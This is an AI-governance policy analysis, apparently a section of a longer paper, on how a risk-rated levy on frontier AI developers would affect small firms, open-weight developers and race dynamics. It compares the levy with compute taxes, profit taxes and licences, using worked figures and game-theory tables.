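A $10 million team to monitor AI agents costs the small developer 2% of its revenue and the large one less than 0.02%. On the earlier scorecard, lowering the containment score from 60 to 20 saves the large developer $27 million a year and the small one $225,000. A small developer runs fewer agents, so it may need a smaller team, but that team would have to cost 1/120 as much, about $83,000, for the savings to be as large relative to its cost.

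If the government weighted incident records as workers' compensation insurers do, a small firm's clean record would earn a smaller discount than a large firm's, widening the gap between them. Customers could widen it further by treating a good rating as a sign of a reliable supplier, because an unaudited developer would then lose sales as well as paying a higher rate.

### What happened to small firms under other rules

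Customers turned towards the biggest suppliers when the European Union began to enforce its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They visited the sites throughout 2018 through a connection that appeared to be from France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted.

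A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. The vendor market had also become 17% more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except that the market for advertising vendors was still 6.3% more concentrated.

The rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have stopped worrying. The researchers also had no good comparison group to show how vendor use would have grown without the law. The researchers trust the early drop more, because three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline. A levy would also put less pressure on customers than the GDPR did. A website that shared data unlawfully risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, whereas a company that buys AI services would not owe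 its supplier's levy.

App developers had to do the compliance work themselves, which is closer to the position of a small AI developer. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps may have been worthless, but according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of successful new apps also fell by more than 40%. But one person can build an app, so even a modest compliance cost can exceed what it earns, while the same cost would matter much less to a company that has raised a billion dollars to train a model.

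Community banks give a better idea of how compliance costs vary with size. American bank supervisors ask them every year how much of their spending goes on compliance. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, compared the smallest quarter of respondents with the largest quarter. In 2024 the smallest had less than $188 million in assets and the largest more than $922 million. The table shows the range of yearly averages from 2015 to 2024.

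| Type of expense | Share spent on compliance, smallest banks | Share spent on compliance, largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11–16% | 6–10% |
| Data processing | 17–22% | 10–14% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41–50% | 26–40% |
| Consulting | 49–64% | 19–30% |
| Legal | 17–31% | 14–21% |

The gap was widest for consulting, which is a form of outside expertise, as an AI audit would be. The gap for legal costs was statistically clear only in 2017. These are the bankers' own estimates, and only about 10% of banks answered each year. Bankers who resent regulation may be more likely to answer and to give high figures. Siems also compared simple averages, so other differences between small and large banks could explain part of the gap.

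The relative burden shrinks more slowly than firms grow, though. Banking Exchange reported that in 2016 compliance took almost 10% of running costs (excluding interest) at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 5% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. If compliance cost every bank the same amount, the larger banks' share would have been about 1% or less, so most of the cost seems to grow with the bank. An audit would probably cost a small AI developer less than a large one, so assuming a single price of $3 million exaggerates the small developer's disadvantage.

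Estimates for the EU's AI Act are a poorer guide because they rest on assumptions that researchers made before the law was final. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) explains that an earlier estimate treated compliance costs as a fixed share of the AI market's value, so it could not show a heavier burden on small firms. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees, €23.2 million of revenue and €3.4 million of research spending. A $3 million audit would use up most of that research budget, so a levy should exempt such companies.

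The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covered much larger models and used the draft of the law that the group judged hardest on developers. It estimated the extra cost of evaluating a model's risks, documenting the model and managing quality. A developer has to do much of that work for each model, however few customers the model has.

### Does this matter if the frontier already has few firms?

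Training costs already keep most companies away from the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American companies do it. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on development, a $3 million audit adds 0.3% to that spending.

Trout accepts in his paper on nuclear insurance that making AI developers liable for catastrophes would create new barriers to entry. But he cites scholars who expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway, meaning that one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. That has not happened so far, since the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026. If several firms can survive at the frontier, extra barriers matter more than he suggests.

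Entrants may also be dangerous. A powerful model can do harm even if its developer has few customers, and a start-up with few assets has less to lose in court than Alphabet does. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F in the Future of Life Institute's grades, although xAI did too, and the grades partly measure how much a company discloses. If a new company is more dangerous, it should pay a higher levy. The levy is unfair only to a company that is as safe as its rivals but cannot afford to prove it.

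### Why Trout would bar wholly owned insurers

Compulsory insurance could favour large developers even more than a levy. Trout proposes barring the largest companies from insuring themselves, partly because doing so would leave the others "out in the cold". Insurers might not enter a market without its biggest customers, and a small developer that could not find cover would have to stop training frontier models.

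Suppose five developers form a mutual that spends $20 million a year on engineers and risk models, however many members it has. Each pays $4 million. If the two largest leave to set up their own insurers, the other three pay $6.7 million each. Barring wholly owned insurers therefore makes the largest developers help pay for a system that their smaller rivals need.

The rule protects small developers only if the mutual treats them fairly. Its largest members could press for safeguards that only they can afford, or refuse to share the risks of a start-up they distrust. Trout suggests that the required amount of cover could rise with a developer's activity, so small developers would need less. He also argues that compulsory insurance keeps premiums down, because the riskiest companies would be the most eager to buy under a voluntary scheme, which would raise the price for everyone.

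A levy would favour large developers if the government accepted developers' audits of themselves, because large developers could do the audits with their existing staff while small ones would have to hire outsiders.

### Four ways to help small developers

The table applies four kinds of relief to the small developer. Without relief, it pays $3.75 million if it refuses an audit, and the best rating would save it $2.25 million before the cost of the audit.

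| Relief | Levy without an audit | Most that a good rating can save | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers with revenue under $1 billion | nothing | nothing | Companies stay just below the threshold |
| Pay for the audit | $3.75 million | $2.25 million | Other developers or taxpayers pay |
| Give new developers a default multiplier of 1.0 | $2.5 million | $1 million | Careless developers avoid audits |
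| Charge 0.1% on the first $1 billion of revenue | $0.75 million | $0.45 million | Less reward for care |

An exemption is the simplest relief, but the government has to choose what to measure. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and gives the developer extra duties. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that this threshold could miss capable models, since DeepSeek reportedly built its model with limited computing power, and that it may raise costs for developers whose models are far smaller than the best-known ones.

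Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers could keep a model just below a computing threshold by arguing over what counts as training. They might, for example, leave out the calculations from a failed training run or those used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustration. This would spare start-ups and put less pressure on the industry to concentrate.

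A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulators could treat companies under common control as one, as they do in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous developers behind the frontier, whom the threshold would leave out.

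Any threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to stop growing. If companies that spent more than $1 billion on development owed a levy of 0.5% of all that spending, a developer that crossed the threshold would owe $5 million at an average rating, plus $3 million for the audit. Siems cites research showing that banks near a regulatory threshold grow more slowly than banks well above or below it.

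The government could reduce the jump by charging only for spending above the threshold, as the FDIC did when it excluded each bank's first $5 billion of uninsured deposits. A developer that spent $1.1 billion would then owe $0.5 million at an average rating. The best rating would save it only $0.45 million, and the audit would not pay for itself until the developer spent about $1.7 billion. The audit would therefore have to be compulsory or free for developers just above the threshold.

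Free audits are the only relief in the table that keeps the full reward for a good rating. Auditing twenty small developers every year at $3 million each would cost $60 million, about a sixth of what the three developers in the example would pay at the standard rate. Some companies would want the free audit mainly for the certificate, so the government would need to limit who could get one. It could also audit small developers every three years, which would cut the average cost to $1 million a year per developer, but developers replace their models within months, so the ratings would often be out of date. Free audits also would not pay for the precautions themselves.

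A default rating spares new companies from proving their safety before they have had time to build anything. American states similarly give new employers a standard unemployment tax rate. But a developer that expected a bad rating would avoid an audit to keep the default, so the default should expire after a year or two. A large company could also keep starting new subsidiaries to get the default rating, unless the government rated the whole group together.

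A lower rate for small developers would cost the government little, since the large developer's standard charge would fall only from $300 million to $296 million. But it would also reduce the small developer's reward for taking care by the same proportion as its bill.

### Developers that give their models away

Some developers publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so that anyone can download and run them. These open-weight developers need separate rules, because they may earn little from a model that millions of people use. They also range from small start-ups to companies as large as Meta, so an exemption for open models would cover large firms as well as small ones.

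The EU's AI Act does not fully exempt developers of free or open-source models. A company that releases a general-purpose model free of charge still counts as its provider, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. TechRepublic reports that providers of open-source models escape some of the Act's transparency duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

A levy on revenue would cost these developers little. A company that spent $200 million on an open model and earned $20 million from it would owe $100,000 at the standard rate. A levy on development spending would charge it $1 million, but the best rating would reduce that by at most $900,000, which is less than the cost of the audit.

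The scorecard in the earlier example would also give open-weight developers bad ratings, whatever their models could do. These developers cannot protect a published model from theft, and users can remove its safeguards. If the developer on that scorecard published its weights and scored 100 (the worst score) on both counts, its multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.22. That increase may be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it makes no sense for a weak model that nobody needs to guard. The rating should therefore depend mainly on what the model can do once users have removed its safeguards, which auditors can test before release.

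The timing of the levy could also favour large developers that sell access to their models. Such a developer can fix or withdraw its model, and the government can charge it again each year. An open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and it may have gone out of business by the time they cause harm. If the government expected an open-weight model to cause $2 million of harm a year for five years, it would have to collect the whole $10 million on release. A small developer might not have the money, and large closed developers would then lose a competitor.

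The government could instead charge the cloud companies that sell access to open models, using each model's multiplier. A cloud company that earned $1 billion from a model would owe $3 million if the model had the best rating and $7.5 million if it had the worst, so it would have a reason to offer safer models. Open-weight developers would have a reason to earn good ratings, without owing money they had never earned. People who ran the models on their own computers would pay nothing, and they would probably include the criminals the government worries about most.

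Taylor Wessing thinks that a company which modifies someone else's open model enough to create a new one would probably become its provider under the AI Act. A levy could follow the same rule, so that a company that removed a model's safeguards would take on its rating. But it should exempt minor changes, or thousands of small businesses would need audits for models they had only slightly adjusted.

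## Would the levy make the race between developers safer?

A risk-rated levy would probably lead competing developers to take precautions that cost money but cause little delay. It would do much less to slow the race, because a lead of a few weeks may be worth more to a developer than the whole levy.

A developer that delays a release for safety tests can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A levy on revenue may therefore have the least effect on the developers most tempted to neglect safety, because a developer that is behind often earns less and would save less from a good rating.

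### When does caution pay?

Suppose two developers, each with $60 billion of revenue, compete for a prize of $2 billion a year in extra profit. Precautions cost $50 million a year and slow a developer down. If both developers take them, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does, its chance falls to 40%. Each developer that skips them also costs both of them $40 million a year in expected losses, because an accident would damage the whole industry.

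The table shows one developer's expected yearly gain. It uses the levies from the earlier example, where the large developer pays $180 million with the best rating and $450 million with the worst.

| This developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no levy | $950 million | $710 million |
| Careless, no levy | $1,160 million | $920 million |
| Careful, after levy | $770 million | $530 million |
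| Careless, after levy | $710 million | $470 million |

Without a levy, each developer gains $210 million by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore careless and end up with $920 million each, although they would each have $950 million if both were careful. With the levy, a careful developer is $60 million better off than a careless one, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other to be careful.

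The gap between the worst-rated and best-rated levies must exceed:

*smallest gap = prize × chance of winning given up + cost of precautions − own losses avoided*

Here that is $200 million + $50 million − $40 million, or $210 million. In the next table, only the prize and the chance given up change.

| Value of winning | No chance given up | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
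| $2 billion | $10 million | $12 million | $30 million | $210 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $110 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

However large the prize, the large developer's $270 million gap easily pays for precautions that don't slow it down, which may include guarding a model against theft. But the gap is far too small to make a developer give up even one percentage point of its chance at a $100 billion prize.

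Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied a similar race over many rounds in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. If the prize is large and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, a 33% to 78% chance of disaster from carelessness creates a dilemma. Developers would do better if all were careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness. At higher risks, they choose caution without intervention. At lower risks, they do better as a group by being careless, and penalties can hold back useful work. In this model, though, a disaster harms only the careless developer, which loses its winnings. If it also harmed the public, penalties would be worthwhile at much lower probabilities of disaster.

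### How much is a short delay worth?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competition between AI developers in which each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. If one of two evenly matched developers falls a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 48.1%.

If the prize were worth $100 billion, that month would cost it $1.9 billion. The $270 million gap would pay for a delay of about four days. Over five years the gap would add up to $1.35 billion, enough to pay for about three weeks. Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed level of racing, so these figures are only illustrative.

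A $100 billion prize is a reasonable guess. Reports value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it lists on the stock market, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

### Would developers notice the levy?

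Developers' finance departments would notice the gap between the best and worst ratings, but it would be small beside what they spend on computing. OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September 2026. At the earlier example's standard rate of 0.5%, it would owe $150 million with the best rating and $375 million with the worst, a gap of $225 million. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter. At that pace, its annual levy would run from $139 million to $348 million, a gap of $209 million.

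These sums are large for a safety budget. OpenAI's gap is more than twice the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so a safety team that could improve the company's rating would have a strong case for more money.

These gaps are small compared with the sums at stake in deciding when to train or release a model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so its gap equals about four days of that spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

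The companies that build data centres spend even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to reach $720–740 billion for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Google alone expects to spend about $200 billion, or $225 million roughly every ten hours. Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud services, which makes it a poor levy base, but it shows the scale on which these companies plan.

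A levy on development spending would be larger for some companies. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, mainly in its Colossus data centres, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Even if the government counted all of that as development spending, the gap would be $1.25 billion, which would cover about three weeks' delay in a race for $100 billion.

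A government could raise the rate. For a developer with $50 billion of revenue, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated levies would have to be $1.9 billion to make up for a month's delay, which takes a standard rate of 4.2%. But then even the best-rated developer would owe almost $1.3 billion a year, about a third of Anthropic's annual operating profit if it kept earning the nearly $1 billion it made in the second quarter. The government could instead charge the best-rated developer nothing and the worst-rated one 3.8% of revenue. This would create the same gap without burdening careful developers, but an error of one point in a 100-point rating would then cost $19 million instead of $2.25 million.

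OpenAI's figures also show how much the levy depends on the definition of revenue. Earlier reports had put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, and a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, about $90 billion, included gross revenue from partnerships. At a 0.5% rate, the $20 billion difference would change OpenAI's standard charge by $100 million, almost half the gap between its charges at the best and worst ratings.

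### Safer developers may race faster

A levy could lose some of its safety benefit if developers respond by speeding up. Gan's model has three developers, each of which divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more powerful. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

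Each developer initially spends 5% of its computing power on safety and 50% on making models more powerful. If every developer has to raise the safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. But developers also raise the share for more powerful models to 75%, because extra safety research leaves less danger for a delay to remove and so gives each of them less reason to go slowly. If they spent 25% on safety and also shared a speed limit chosen to maximise their joint profit, the chance would be 4.1%.

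Like the higher safety share, a levy that rewards audited precautions makes developers more careful but barely changes what each gains from speed. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 75% starting point is one group's judgment and the developers in Gan's model care only about who leads at the end, not about sales along the way.

The levy's audits might also help developers keep to a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. According to Gan's summary of their results, high risk can rule out endless racing, but hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it. An auditor who could confirm that both had slowed would make the slowdown easier to sustain, provided the law allowed the auditor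 to tell both firms.

### What happens when computing power gets dearer?

Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied a different way to influence the race in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They asked whether developers would become safer if computing power cost more. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

*performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β*

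*safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and the exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a model safe as it gets more powerful. "Safety" means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a score of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

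A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects the prize only if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if somebody does. Each chooses how much computing power to buy and how to divide it, given what its rivals choose.

When the developers are identical, dearer computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a price rise makes developers halve their computing power for both purposes. Starting from a 90% chance that one developer avoids disaster:

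| Value of θ | Change in safety score | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 to 12.7 | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 7.6 | 88.3% |

When θ is 2, the developers' models become weaker, and weaker models are so much easier to control that this outweighs the lost safety research. When θ is 0.5, the lost safety research matters more, so the price rise reduces safety. Nobody knows which case describes real AI systems. The researchers had some evidence that safety improves with computing power, but far less than they had for performance.

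Subsidising one developer's computing power can also backfire. A huge subsidy makes the race very safe, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make the race less safe, as rivals cut corners to catch up. If one developer is already more productive and safety is very hard to maintain in powerful models, halving the price of computing power for either developer is worse than giving no subsidy.

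These results come from a computer search for choices that no developer would want to change. The researchers checked the results at many settings but did not prove them mathematically. The model also leaves out companies that enter or quit the race, which matters for very large subsidies.

Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Jensen thinks that discounts for passing a safety audit are "probably much better". Such discounts follow the same principle as a risk-rated levy, but the model did not test Jensen's judgment. An audit discount should be less likely to backfire than a subsidy for one favoured developer, because a rival can earn the same discount by becoming safer.

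### How do flat computing taxes and profit taxes compare?

A flat tax on computing power discourages activity without directly rewarding care. It would fall mostly on development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went on something other than serving paying customers. The tax would also fall on safety research, as would a levy on development spending.

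An ordinary profit tax has little effect on developers' care or activity. A 20% tax on the developers in the first table, with full deductions for costs and losses, would reduce every gain by a fifth. Against a careful rival, a careless developer would keep $928 million and a careful one $760 million, so carelessness would still be more profitable.

A tax on the winner's exceptional profits could do more. If it took half the $2 billion prize, the gap needed to make caution worthwhile would fall from $210 million to $110 million. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a race model to a similar idea, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the model, a developer cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which pushes its rivals to do the same. The model's "enmity" setting measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory compared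 with a disaster. Sharing the winner's profits might lower enmity, because the losers would have less to fear from a rival's victory.

Anthropic's accounts show which charges a developer would owe while losing money. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million. Nolan (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but $72.4 billion of that came from accounting changes in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares.

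| Charge | Anthropic's bill for the half-year | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-rated levy, 0.5% of revenue before the multiplier | $49 million to $122 million | Rewards precautions that auditors can see | Small |
| Flat 1% tax on computing costs | $90 million | Uncertain, and could be harmful | Discourages training and use |
| 20% tax on operating profit | nothing | Almost none | Almost none |

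A profit tax thus collects nothing in the years when a developer may be racing hardest. The levy and the computing tax must still be paid in those years, which strengthens the incentive but could push a weak company towards insolvency. Large tech companies are also running short of spare cash. According to Finance.ua, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

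### Developers beyond the government's reach

A levy that applies to only one of the two developers in the first table would make that developer careful and leave its rival careless. The rival would then win the prize 60% of the time. The careful developer would get $530 million a year, down from $920 million before the levy. It could recover the $390 million difference by moving abroad and becoming careless again, so it would have a reason to leave unless moving cost more than that.

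In Gan's model of three developers, if one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

The government can reduce developers' incentive to move by charging the levy on sales in its territory, wherever the developer is based. But if the country accounts for 40% of the rival's revenue, the rival's gap is $108 million, about half the $210 million needed. At the 0.5% rate, the country would have to account for about 78% of the rival's revenue. A country with a smaller share would need a higher rate or an agreement with other countries.

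A tax based on where computers are located is easier to escape. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever taxes on electricity or water are lowest. Companies cannot easily move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one elsewhere or rent computing power abroad.

### Does paying become permission?

Critics could object that a developer that pays for its risk will feel entitled to take it. A study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) gives this some support. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service and felt less guilty about being late.

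AI developers may respond differently, since they have shareholders and lawyers and already make most decisions on financial grounds. But a levy could weaken the pressure that staff, customers and the public put on a reckless company, especially if its managers could claim to have paid for the danger. A government might also come to rely on the revenue, which would rise as developers became less safe.

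Paying the levy would not give the people at risk any say in whether the developer takes that risk. If a disaster killed thousands of people, the money the developer had paid beforehand would not make its choice acceptable. Faivre and Cen treat taxes as a complement to other rules and doubt that taxes suit every harm, particularly violations of rights such as privacy.

The best reply is to set a minimum standard that developers cannot pay to avoid. A government could require a licence to train a frontier model, and refuse one to any developer that failed to isolate its tests from the internet or protect its models from theft. It could also ban some activities. The levy would then reward developers for exceeding the minimum. Banks and nuclear plants already pay charges based on risk and answer to regulators who can shut them down.

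A licence also deters carelessness when the prize is too large for the levy to offset. If a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue had to stop selling its models for a month, it would lose about $4.2 billion in sales, over 18 times the difference between its lowest and highest possible levies. In the two-developer example, an effective ban on carelessness would leave each developer with $950 million before any levy.

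It would also bind developers that dismiss the danger. Gan's paper on computing power cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. In the example, a developer that expects no losses from its own carelessness needs a gap of $250 million rather than $210 million, so a levy set for the average developer may not change the behavior of the most confident one.

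A licence could limit speed too. When Gan's three developers follow a common rule that delays the most powerful systems by up to 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. That is a larger reduction than they achieve by devoting five times as much of their computing power to safety while still racing.

The levy can partly make up for the weaknesses of licences. Inspectors must decide what counts as safe enough, and a developer that has passed has no further reason to improve. A regulator may also hesitate to stop a company worth over a trillion dollars because of a minor failing, but it could raise the company's levy immediately.
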